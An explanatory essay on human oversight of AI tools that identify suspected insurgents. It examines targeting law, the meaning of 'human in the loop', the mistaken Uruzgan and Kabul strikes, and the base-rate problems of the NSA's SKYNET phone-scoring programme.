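# Human control over AI that identifies threats in counterinsurgency

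## Insurgents, targeting and the meaning of a human in the loop

Counterinsurgency is military, police and political action against an armed group that fights a government or an occupying force from within a population. The best-known recent cases are the American-led campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, and Israel's operations in the West Bank and Gaza are similar in many ways. In all of them, insurgents look like civilians. Unlike soldiers in a conventional army, who wear uniforms, drive marked vehicles and sleep in barracks, insurgents dress like their neighbours and go home to their families. Even a rifle proves little, since policemen and guards carry rifles too.

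Armed forces use software to help separate insurgents from civilians. Programs score phone records, match faces and irises, identify vehicles and people in drone video, and produce lists of suspected militants. A person usually still approves the strike or arrest, but what that person is deciding depends on what they have checked. An officer may have weighed the evidence that a man is a militant, or may have checked only that he is at home.

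### Why identification is the hard part

While fighting continued in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iraq, the law scholars Blank and Guiora (2010) wrote that the forces there faced a "disturbing lack of clarity" about both their mission and the identity of the enemy. The enemy is hard to identify partly because fighters conceal themselves and partly because some do not fight all the time. A man may farm for most of the month and bury a bomb one night, so an observer who watches him on any other day sees a man who really is farming.

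Mistakes also do more damage in counterinsurgency than in most wars. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location*, a student paper from the US Marine Corps School of Advanced Warfighting, Al Nahyan (2019) ranks the counterinsurgents' own errors as the insurgents' most valuable weapon, because the insurgents can publicise and embellish them. A government that needs the population's support loses some of it each time it hits the wrong house. The Department of Defense's general counsel, Caroline Krass, made much the same point in 2023 when she called the protection of civilians "both a moral necessity and a strategic imperative".

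Commanders need to identify people whatever their strategy. Some put the safety and goodwill of the population first, while others put destroying the armed group first, often beginning with its leaders. (Al Nahyan reports research both for and against the view that killing leaders works.) Soldiers protecting a market have to know who threatens it, and soldiers raiding a leader's hideout have to find the right man.

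### Whom an attacker may target

The basic rule of distinction in the law of armed conflict allows an attacker to direct force at enemy fighters and military objects, but not at civilians or civilian objects. Both Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". That phrase alone leaves much unresolved. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its *Interpretive Guidance* on what direct participation means, and much of the later argument starts there.

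On the ICRC's reading, a civilian can lose protection through a single act if it meets three requirements. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains two of them. The act must be likely to harm the other side's military operations or capacity, or to kill protected people or destroy their property. It must also cause that harm directly, in one step, for example as an integral part of a specific coordinated operation. The ICRC's online casebook gives the third, belligerent nexus, which means that the act's purpose must be to help one party to the conflict and hurt another, which excludes an ordinary armed robbery. Preparation for the act counts as part of it, as do the journeys there and back. Soldiers may therefore attack a man planting a bomb while he carries it to the site, buries it or walks home, but not when he is in his field the next day.

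A member of an organised armed group loses protection from attack if he has a continuous combat function, the ICRC's term for a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding acts that amount to direct participation in hostilities. He loses it for as long as he belongs to the group, even while asleep. A man does not lose protection for cooking for fighters, praying with them or marrying a commander's sister. The ICRC drew the category narrowly because membership of such groups is often informal and secret and may follow family or tribe, so a wider test would include relatives and sympathisers.

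Sensors record associations, such as who phones whom and which car stops at which house, but the legal test concerns a person's function. A cousin and a courier can have the same pattern of calls, so software cannot distinguish them from call records alone.

The United States does not simply adopt the ICRC's scheme. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which, as the article's title indicates, bases the judgement on all the circumstances. That is a looser test for a commander and probably a harder one to turn into code.

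Two further duties apply even when the identification is right. The attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, for instance by checking the target again, choosing another weapon or delaying the attack. If harm to civilians still seems likely, the rule of proportionality forbids the attack when that harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. No formula exists for weighing the two, and a wrong identification distorts the comparison because the attacker then counts harm to a civilian as military advantage.

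*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), an ICRC report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with added observations from the organisation, sets out the ICRC's position that people must make these legal determinations themselves. They may use a program's output as one source among others. The ICRC thinks that relying on a single output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all the available information.

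### Doubt and positive identification

Evidence about insurgents is seldom complete, so the law needs a rule for doubt. Under Article 50(1) of the first Additional Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat the person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar rule for homes, schools and places of worship. The Protocol binds 174 states, but not the United States. The 2015 US Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", but since its revision in July 2023, commanders must presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a lawful target.

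Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, had urged the change in 2016. He welcomed it in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published on the academy's law-of-war blog, Articles of War, but warned against reading too much into it. He argued that some doubt does not bar an attack. The law forbids an attack that a reasonable attacker would not have made in the same circumstances and with the same information. In his example, a man walking near a road with digging tools may be on his way to bury a bomb, or he may be a farmer or builder on his way to work.

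Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, took the other side in the same series, in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*. He pointed out that if the presumption is removed from the manual's own example, only the definition of a civilian remains. He also saw the presumption as a "COIN hangover" (COIN is the military abbreviation for counterinsurgency). An army field manual had told soldiers to treat doubtful cases as civilian, a practice stricter than the law, and Cox wanted the army to drop the habit as it turned to other kinds of war. His complaint may be fair for a war between armies, but it has much less force in a counterinsurgency, where the habit comes from.

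The manual's example involves a person about whom there is no relevant information. Once a program scores every phone user in a province, there is a little information about each of them, and the question becomes whether a score is the kind of information that can rebut the presumption.

Soldiers work from rules of engagement more than from treaties. In US forces the usual term is positive identification, which means "reasonable certainty" (the wording on the rules-of-engagement card for Iraq) that a person or object is a lawful target. Commanders impose this standard to carry out the legal duty to verify targets, and they can set it higher than the law requires. A soldier who meets it must still take the required precautions and judge whether the attack is proportionate.

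The term "positive identification" is a little misleading, because it concerns a person's status, and his identity may not matter. A soldier can have positive identification of a stranger who is shooting at him but lack it for a man whose name, face and address he knows. A perfect match between a fingerprint and a file establishes who someone is, but his status still depends on whether the file is right.

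In his Articles of War post, Schmitt objects to treating any such phrase as a fixed mark on a scale of certainty. He argues that the doubt a commander may accept depends on the circumstances, including the risk to civilians from a mistake and the value of the target, with more doubt tolerable when the target is more valuable. Software with an alert threshold works in the way he rejects, since it flags everyone above the threshold and no one below it, regardless of the circumstances. But his sliding scale is also risky, because if a program wrongly labels a man a senior commander, the label raises the man's value as a target and therefore the doubt that the attacker may accept about the label. Schmitt's safeguard is that the attacker must discount the target's value by the uncertainty of the identification, which works only if somebody knows how uncertain the identification is.

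### One target from detection to assessment

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense the targeting doctrines of several armed forces into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. American joint doctrine has six phases. Al Nahyan describes a faster cycle for counterinsurgency: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate. These models differ more in their labels than in the work they describe, and in practice the steps overlap or happen in a different order.

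Suppose a foreign force notices a man in a provincial town because of an informant's tip, drone footage, or a phone that was near two bombings. Software can be involved even at this stage. Analysts cannot listen to every call or watch every hour of video, so a program that filters the material largely determines which people they look at.

Analysts next identify the man and work out what he does. Over days or weeks they build up a pattern of life, the military's phrase for where someone sleeps, whom he meets and when he travels. Programs can match his face, tie his phone to an address, or compare his movements with those of men already under suspicion. Blanchard and Bruun give that sort of correlation as an example of how software can generate target lists. Al Nahyan goes further and proposes using commercial image-recognition software, such as Amazon Rekognition, to pick out high-value targets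 automatically, because the target has often moved by the time human analysts finish. He also expects this to reduce civilian deaths. That is plausible where tired analysts cause the errors, but where the data are misleading, automation removes time in which an analyst might have noticed the problem.

If the analysts are satisfied, they nominate the man, meaning they propose him for attack. Other staff vet the nomination before he goes on a target list. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have written standards for the vetting and for the types of list. In the quicker cycle, the nomination often comes first and prompts the search. Software can generate and rank nominations, so the vetting staff may receive a name that no analyst proposed.

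A commander then decides whether to attack, often with legal advice. The questions are now whether the building is on the no-strike list, how many people are likely to be inside or next door, and which weapon would do the least damage around it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) set out procedures for the no-strike list and for estimating collateral damage, and software can do much of the calculation. Blanchard and Bruun report that one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition.

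Before the strike, the crew must find the man again and make sure the person in view is the person on the list. A program may track his phone or send an alert when he reaches a given place.

After an attack, staff assess the result. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), since replaced, they judged the damage to the target, the collateral damage and the effectiveness of the munition, and could recommend another attack. Software can compare images from before and after, but an image of a destroyed house does not show whether the dead man was a militant. In the quicker cycle, this matters for the next operation, because analysts use what they find to look for new leads. If they have mistakenly recorded the man as a militant, his contacts will look like a militant's contacts.

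Detaining, searching and refusing passage follow the same steps. The ICRC lists decisions about whom to detain, and for how long, among the possible uses of military software. At a checkpoint, a camera or a soldier detects someone, and a database or a document identifies him. An earlier watchlist entry serves as the nomination, and a soldier or an officer decides whether to arrest him, search his car or turn him back. Assessment consists of interrogating or releasing him, but often there is none.

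Detention and checkpoint screening differ from attacks in their consequences and legal grounds, since proportionality in the sense above applies to attacks. A detainee can dispute the decision, and a commander can release him. But a checkpoint may process thousands of people with little time for each, and wrongly turning away a woman on her way to a hospital may leave no record that anyone later examines.

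### In the loop for which step?

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or scores information and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. It may describe a situation, predict what will happen or propose a course of action. Older systems follow fixed rules and give the same answer to the same input. Newer ones use machine learning to derive criteria from examples, and their output reflects how closely something resembles those examples, which makes it harder for a user to see why the system gave a particular answer. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) use the common term but question the word "support", because in many cases these systems appear to diminish the human role.

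An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. There is still no agreement on exactly what the term covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the Pentagon to update its own definitions in Directive 3000.09.

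The same weapon can fall into either category. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun sensibly conclude that labelling the hardware is of limited use, and that one should look at how people and machine divide the tasks in a given operation.

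With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve a particular step before proceeding, whereas with a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Neither phrase means much unless the step is specified. The hand-over point is the step past which the machine may not continue without a person's decision. A targeting process may have one or several such points.

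Suppose a program has scored the phone records of everyone in the province and ranked the man in the provincial town near the top. A second program finds his house. A colonel then receives a file with his name, his address, a photograph of the building and an estimate that two civilians live next door. She asks for a smaller bomb, waits until the neighbours have gone out, and approves the strike. Her review is substantive and may save two lives, and a spokesman can truthfully say that a human was in the loop. Yet nobody decided that the man was a militant. He went from detection through identification to nomination on his score alone, and the file gave the colonel no evidence she could use to dispute it. The only hand-over point was at approval. If there had been another at identification, an analyst would have had to go through the calls and state what, if anything, the man does for the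 armed group.

Holland Michel describes how a single system can merge several analyses that separate people used to make, which leaves the user to decide only whether to rely on the result. The ICRC warns that such a user may become a "rubber stamp". This worry is behind the demand for meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and authority to actually make the decision.

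According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, so the latest public edition dates from 2018. The revision describes current practice as human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees systems with a human on the loop, in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". It is unclear from this statement whether adding a name to a list counts as such a decision. The doctrine's definition of human in the loop is also weaker than it may look, because a person can meet it by starting a search program, without approving anything the program finds.

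### The ways a system can be wrong

The base rate is the share of people in the searched population who are real threats. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless people whom a system flags, and the miss rate is the share of real threats it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real threats. Precision matters most to a commander looking at a name on a list, and it depends on the base rate as much as on the system. Where militants are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce a list of mostly harmless people. This is a concern with the US National Security Agency's scoring of phone users in Pakistan.

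Lowering the alert threshold makes the software miss fewer militants but flag more harmless people, and raising it does the reverse. Both errors are hard to measure in a war because doing so requires a reliable record of who was a militant, and the force wanted the software because it had no such record.

The effect of a false alarm depends on the machine's role. Blanchard and Bruun note that in an autonomous weapon system, a false alarm leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes. In a decision-support system, it does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so preventing harm depends on how well that person checks the output. The ICRC expects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, particularly where the output fits what the user already believes. This may easily happen when a user has asked the system to find militants and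 receives a list of them.

Haste leaves even less room for checking. Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut some searches for targets from hours to minutes, and other tasks from minutes to seconds. US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties instead recommends "tactical patience", which means slowing down.

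## Two mistaken strikes made on human judgement: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

Taking more time does not by itself prevent a mistaken strike. In Uruzgan province in February 2010 and in Kabul in August 2021, American forces watched vehicles from drones for hours, decided that the people in them were militants, and killed civilians. Neither official account describes a program scoring the drivers or nominating the vehicles. People made every decision from detection to approval, so the two strikes give some idea of the human performance a machine should be compared with.

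### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

US special forces and Afghan troops were fighting insurgents near the village of Khod when they noticed three vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. The American ground commander believed the people in the vehicles were insurgents moving round his flank to reinforce the others. Attack helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

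The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the convoy was about seven miles from the ground commander, so he depended on what others told him. His main source was the crew of a Predator drone, who tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours from an air base in Nevada. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. For example, observers had seen two children among the vehicles before the attack, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

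Several people could have objected to the strike. The drone crew could have insisted that children were present. McHale found that the command posts above the ground commander functioned poorly and failed to analyse the reports and tell him that the vehicles were not a threat. The commander himself had no clear idea of who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. McHale nevertheless credited him with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop for several hours, but waiting did little good because the information he received during that time was wrong.

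He was also under some pressure to decide. A gunship had escorted the helicopters that took off from a nearby special forces base at 02:45, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of a long essay on the strike. At 05:31 the gunship's commander warned that he was almost out of fuel and could stay at most five more minutes without a fire mission, according to the next part, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

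McHale mostly blamed training, communication and poor decisions. But Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses transcripts of what the American personnel said to each other at the time to argue that they had already decided a strike was desirable and then worked together to make it justifiable under the rules. If he is right, the crews remembered the rules of engagement and treated them as conditions to satisfy. The transcripts cannot settle whether he is right, because a crew that sincerely believed it was watching insurgents would also talk about whether it had met the conditions for a strike. Still, Holder's reading casts doubt on one of McHale's main remedies, intensive training in identifying and attacking combatants under those same rules.

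The other remedies included harder counterinsurgency exercises, standard terminology, and a mobile team to train command posts in the field. McHale also wanted the units retrained in reporting civilian casualties, which the Los Angeles Times says took 12 hours in this case. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The U.S. Air Force replied in *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010), acknowledging mistakes and pointing out that its drone had fired no weapons.

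### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, an attack at the airport by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Over the next three days, US forces there expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, told reporters on 17 September that in the 36 hours before the US strike his people had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring report was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

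As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla drove up at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out, met a third and took a computer bag from him. The attackers at the airport had also used a computer bag. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that ran the operation, had the car followed.

At 9:35 the car reached a compound that contained an office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International, although the Americans learned this only later. The men unloaded bags and jugs there shortly before 11:20. At about the same time, the strike cell received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon several men loaded the car's boot with what the observers took to be explosives. At 4:51 the driver, by now alone, backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport and a man walked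 up to the car. The observers took him for a co-conspirator. A missile hit the car at 4:53.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and everything he did was consistent with an ordinary day's work. Observers found it sinister because of where they had first seen him, and each suspicious interpretation made the next one easier to accept. To someone who already suspects a driver of being a bomber, containers in his car look like explosives and a man who greets him looks like an accomplice. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), neither Ahmadi nor anything in the car posed any risk to US forces. The strike killed three men and seven children.

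McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", since the team had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing he said his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true. Eight hours is a long time to watch a car, but the team watched it on only one day and still did not know who the driver was at the end.

As precautions, the team waited until the car had stopped and set the missile to explode inside it. McKenzie thought the team had reached "reasonable certainty", the standard for positive identification, and believed the area was clear of civilians. Yet video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound. According to CBS News, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters that the observers "100% did not pick up on the child". In Uruzgan, by contrast, the attack went ahead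 even though observers had seen children.

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He doubted that the intelligence itself was at fault and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, thought the mistake was linking it to that particular house and car. The magazine also reported that the support teams operating the drones could pass context to the strike cell only by secure chat, so anyone on those teams who had doubts would have had to type them.

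He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One of his ideas was red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. He also told reporters not to generalise from a strike he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that the strike raises questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. Uruzgan supports the objection, because a different team made a similar mistake there eleven years earlier, in open country and without a bombing three days before.

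No one was punished for the Kabul strike, according to Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Won't Punish Anyone over Kabul Drone Strike That Killed 10 Civilians* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said's earlier description of an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. That may be accurate, but it also means no particular person had the job of stopping the strike.

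The assessment after the strike was also wrong. The strike cell reported a second explosion, which Central Command cited as evidence that the car had carried explosives, but the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* show that within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator.

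### A mistaken shooting in 2009

People on the ground make similar mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) recalls a battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. He was leading Rangers, an elite US infantry force, and they had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

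Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to decide whether to kill in close ground combat. He argues that weapons that select their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Telling which requires understanding intent and context, and in his view software only compares its input with patterns it has learned.

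His own story is awkward evidence for this, because it shows an experienced man with every advantage he could ask for using his own judgement and getting it wrong. Software might not have helped much either. He writes that every input he had pointed to the same conclusion, so a program given only those inputs would have found no contradiction to flag. It would have needed independent information, such as the positions of his own men.

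### Alerts as a check on people

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) more specifically suggest using AI to warn people of things they tend to miss. The proposal comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US government and has analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm. That work grew out of studies of friendly fire, including a case from the Iraq war in which a pilot attached information about a threat to the wrong location.

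One alert would detect people entering the area around a target while the operators are concentrating on the target itself. Another would compare recent images with those used to estimate collateral damage and point out changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. If operators lost a suspect's car in traffic and began following a similar one, a program could warn them that it was a different car. Software could also recognise protected symbols such as the red cross, though a person would have to judge whether the place was still protected. All of these are decision-support systems that do not identify anyone as a militant.

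Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to the Kabul strike and conclude that AI might have helped to avert it, though they stress that much more work is needed. The alert for new arrivals looks the most useful, because it might have detected the child. But the car was in that compound for only two minutes before the missile hit, so someone would have had to see the warning, believe it and call off the strike almost at once. The swap alert would not have gone off, since the team followed the same Corolla all day and was wrong about it from the start. In Uruzgan, an alert would have alerted the crew to children whom observers had already seen.

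There is little evidence that armed forces use such tools. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the Australian military has run field experiments on recognising protected symbols, with useful results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration by the software company Palantir. One of its tools searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other listed sites. Another, part of an application the US Air Force uses, detects civilians passing through, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. The demonstration shows that the function exists, but not that it has stopped a strike. There seems to be no public record of a field test of the swap alert.

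Militaries may have little incentive to adopt these tools. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to acquire equipment for its value in protecting civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that such tools are very useful but would not apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict worries that the speed AI offers will conflict with the need to examine who is near a target.

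### Should machines decide more?

These cases give some support to the view that people are bad at identifying threats and that machines should do more of it. The Kabul team had just seen 13 colleagues killed and was expecting a white Corolla, whereas a program can at least apply the same threshold every day.

However, investigators examined these strikes because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often people err. CNA uses a better measure, the share of all strikes that harm civilians. Anyone who wants machines to decide more would need that figure for both people and the machine in similar conditions.

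People can also improve without a machine. CNA analysed incidents in Afghanistan from 2009, and commanders changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints in response. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. CNA was assessing measures it had helped to design, but the result at least suggests that the error rate depends heavily on the instructions people work under.

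Some good decisions are never investigated. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a convoy he was escorting in Afghanistan in 2010 came under fire from a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

Others draw the opposite lesson, that a machine trained on analysts' readings would repeat their mistakes, and some machines would. A developer who trained a program on the strike cell's judgements from that day would teach it that men loading containers into a Corolla are loading explosives. Checking those judgements against the official record would not have exposed the error at first, because the Pentagon defended the strike for 19 days. The program could then repeat the strike cell's mistake with every car that fitted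 the pattern.

The objection is much weaker against a program that learns to detect a person in a courtyard or to tell two cars apart. Anyone can check the labels it learns from against the video without knowing who is a militant. The program will still make mistakes, but its labels need not reflect the suspicion that misled the observers in Kabul. Labels such as "militant" or "accomplice" are harder to correct, because someone has to find out who the person was. In Kabul, that happened after reporters had identified Ahmadi and questioned the official account. To correct such labels reliably, a military would also have to investigate strikes that nobody had challenged.

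## Scoring phone users in Pakistan: the NSA's SKYNET

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had seven phone identifiers that it attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. It also had call records for about 55 million other identifiers in Pakistan. In a programme called SKYNET, its analysts tried to use the seven to find more couriers among the 55 million. They knew the roles of almost none of these phone users, which made the problem with labels extreme.

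Couriers were worth finding because they could lead to the people who sent them. The Intercept (2015) noted that the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place partly through a courier's calling patterns. It also published two sets of SKYNET slides, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that describe an experiment and its preliminary results. The public does not know what the NSA did with the program afterwards, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about it.

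### How the search worked

Counterterrorism agencies traditionally work outwards from known suspects and partly discovered plots, according to Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019). NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), the slides on the courier experiment, describes analysts looking for different people who used their phones in similar ways, rather than following chains of calls from known suspects. In principle, this could reveal a courier who had never phoned anyone under suspicion.

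The program used records of which phones were in contact, when and where (metadata), but not the content of the calls. The analysts calculated 80 features for each identifier. One was the number of different mobile-network cells a phone had used, which showed that the known couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani users. Others described calling habits, such as the average number of incoming calls a day.

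The second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), gives more of the reasoning. The NSA had pieced together a rough courier route through Waziristan, Peshawar and Faisalabad, including days of the week, from the targets' own descriptions. The analysts then asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who left the area shortly after he came. They also looked for people who only received calls, often switched their phones off, or kept changing handsets or SIM cards.

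Each of these habits has innocent explanations. A lorry driver may travel between Peshawar and Lahore every week, and someone short of money may let others call them. The analysts relied on the combination being rare. They also scored identifiers, which do not match exactly to people, because one man may carry three SIM cards and a family may share a phone.

They first averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. To catch half the couriers, this method had to flag 20 per cent of harmless phones, which would be 11 million in a population of 55 million. They then switched to a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones using a series of questions about their features, and the program combines the trees' results into a score.

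### A test with seven couriers

With so few examples, the analysts used a leave-one-out test. For each of the seven courier identifiers, they trained the program on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, then checked how highly it scored the one left out. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani identifiers, which they assumed were all harmless.

The random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at a miss rate of 50 per cent. The analysts then searched NSA reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these numbers to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent at the same miss rate.

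These figures are less exact than they look because the sample was small. Half of seven couriers is three or four, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is eight. Another random sample might easily have produced five false alarms or twelve. The assumption that all the random phones were harmless matters less, because if there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two.

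The added training data are more of a concern. A phone number can appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a courier's brother, and choosing numbers for their travel patterns tends to confirm the analysts' existing idea of how couriers travel. After the addition, the mean reciprocal rank, another of the NSA's own measures, fell slightly from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure averages one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so a lower value is worse.

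When the slides drew renewed attention in 2016, Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quoted Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as saying that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training. The slides show that the analysts avoided this problem for the couriers by holding each one out of training, but not whether they also kept the random phones used in training apart from those used in testing. If they did not, the program had already been trained to treat those phones as harmless, and the actual false alarm rate could be much higher than 0.008 per cent.

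Ball's other criticism is harder to answer. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. Seven couriers who serve the same leaders may share routes and habits, which would make the seventh easier to find from the other six than a courier from another network. DST Group's *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), a report by Australian defence scientists, argues more generally that tests on held-out data are not enough and that someone must also validate the quality of the data.

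### The base-rate calculation

Suppose the NSA's figures are right. A false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent sounds negligible, but applied to 55 million identifiers it gives 4,400 false alarms. If there were 1,000 couriers in the population, the program would find 500 of them and miss 500. The precision would then be:

500 ÷ (500 + 4,400) ≈ 10 per cent

About nine in ten people on the list would be harmless. At the earlier rate of 0.18 per cent, there would be 99,000 false alarms, and about one in every 200 people listed would be a courier.

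The figure of 1,000 couriers is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Couriers among 55 million | Couriers found | Precision at 0.008% false alarms | Precision at 0.18% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 1% | about 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 10% | about 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 53% | about 5% |

Chatham House estimates about 15,000 false alarms, but it applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million, whereas the NSA searched 55 million identifiers. Using the smaller number does not change its conclusion that the model was "not effective in its own right", though Chatham House accepts that the results show such data have some predictive value. If there were 1,000 couriers, a phone picked at random would have a 1 in 55,000 chance of belonging to one, and a phone the model flagged would have a chance of about 1 in 10. That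 improvement is enormously helpful for deciding which records to read next, but a 1 in 10 chance is a terrible basis for deciding whom to kill.

Human review could make up some of the difference, but it would be slow. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to go through a phone's records, look for other intelligence about its owner and reach a conclusion. A team of twenty would take a little over a year to review the 4,900 phones on the shorter list, and more than 22 years to review the 99,500 on the longer one. If a commander wanted answers within a month, the team would have just under 40 minutes per phone on the shorter list and about two minutes per phone on the longer one.

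The reviewers would also make mistakes. Suppose they recognised 80 per cent of the couriers and wrongly accepted only 5 per cent of the harmless people. They would pass on 400 couriers and 220 harmless people from the shorter list, a great improvement, though about one name in three would still be wrong. They would pass on the same 400 couriers and 4,950 harmless people from the longer list.

Analysts would probably start with the highest scores and stop when they ran out of time. This makes the work manageable, but they would need to know the precision at the top of the ranking, which the NSA had no direct way to measure. The same problem arises with Lavender, an Israeli system that also scored people.

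### Already under surveillance

When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million identifiers, they had no list of true couriers to compare with the results, so they counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the NSA had already "tasked", meaning placed under surveillance. With the extra training data, 6 of the top 100 and 21 of the top 500 had been tasked. Random selection would have produced 0.13 and 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track.

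The program was clearly finding phones that interested the NSA. But the agency puts phones under surveillance to learn about their users, and its suspicions may be wrong or unrelated to couriers. According to The Intercept, the part of the list visible on the slide includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The category also seems to have been broad. If the random baseline applies to the whole population searched, the NSA already had about 70,000 of those phones under surveillance.

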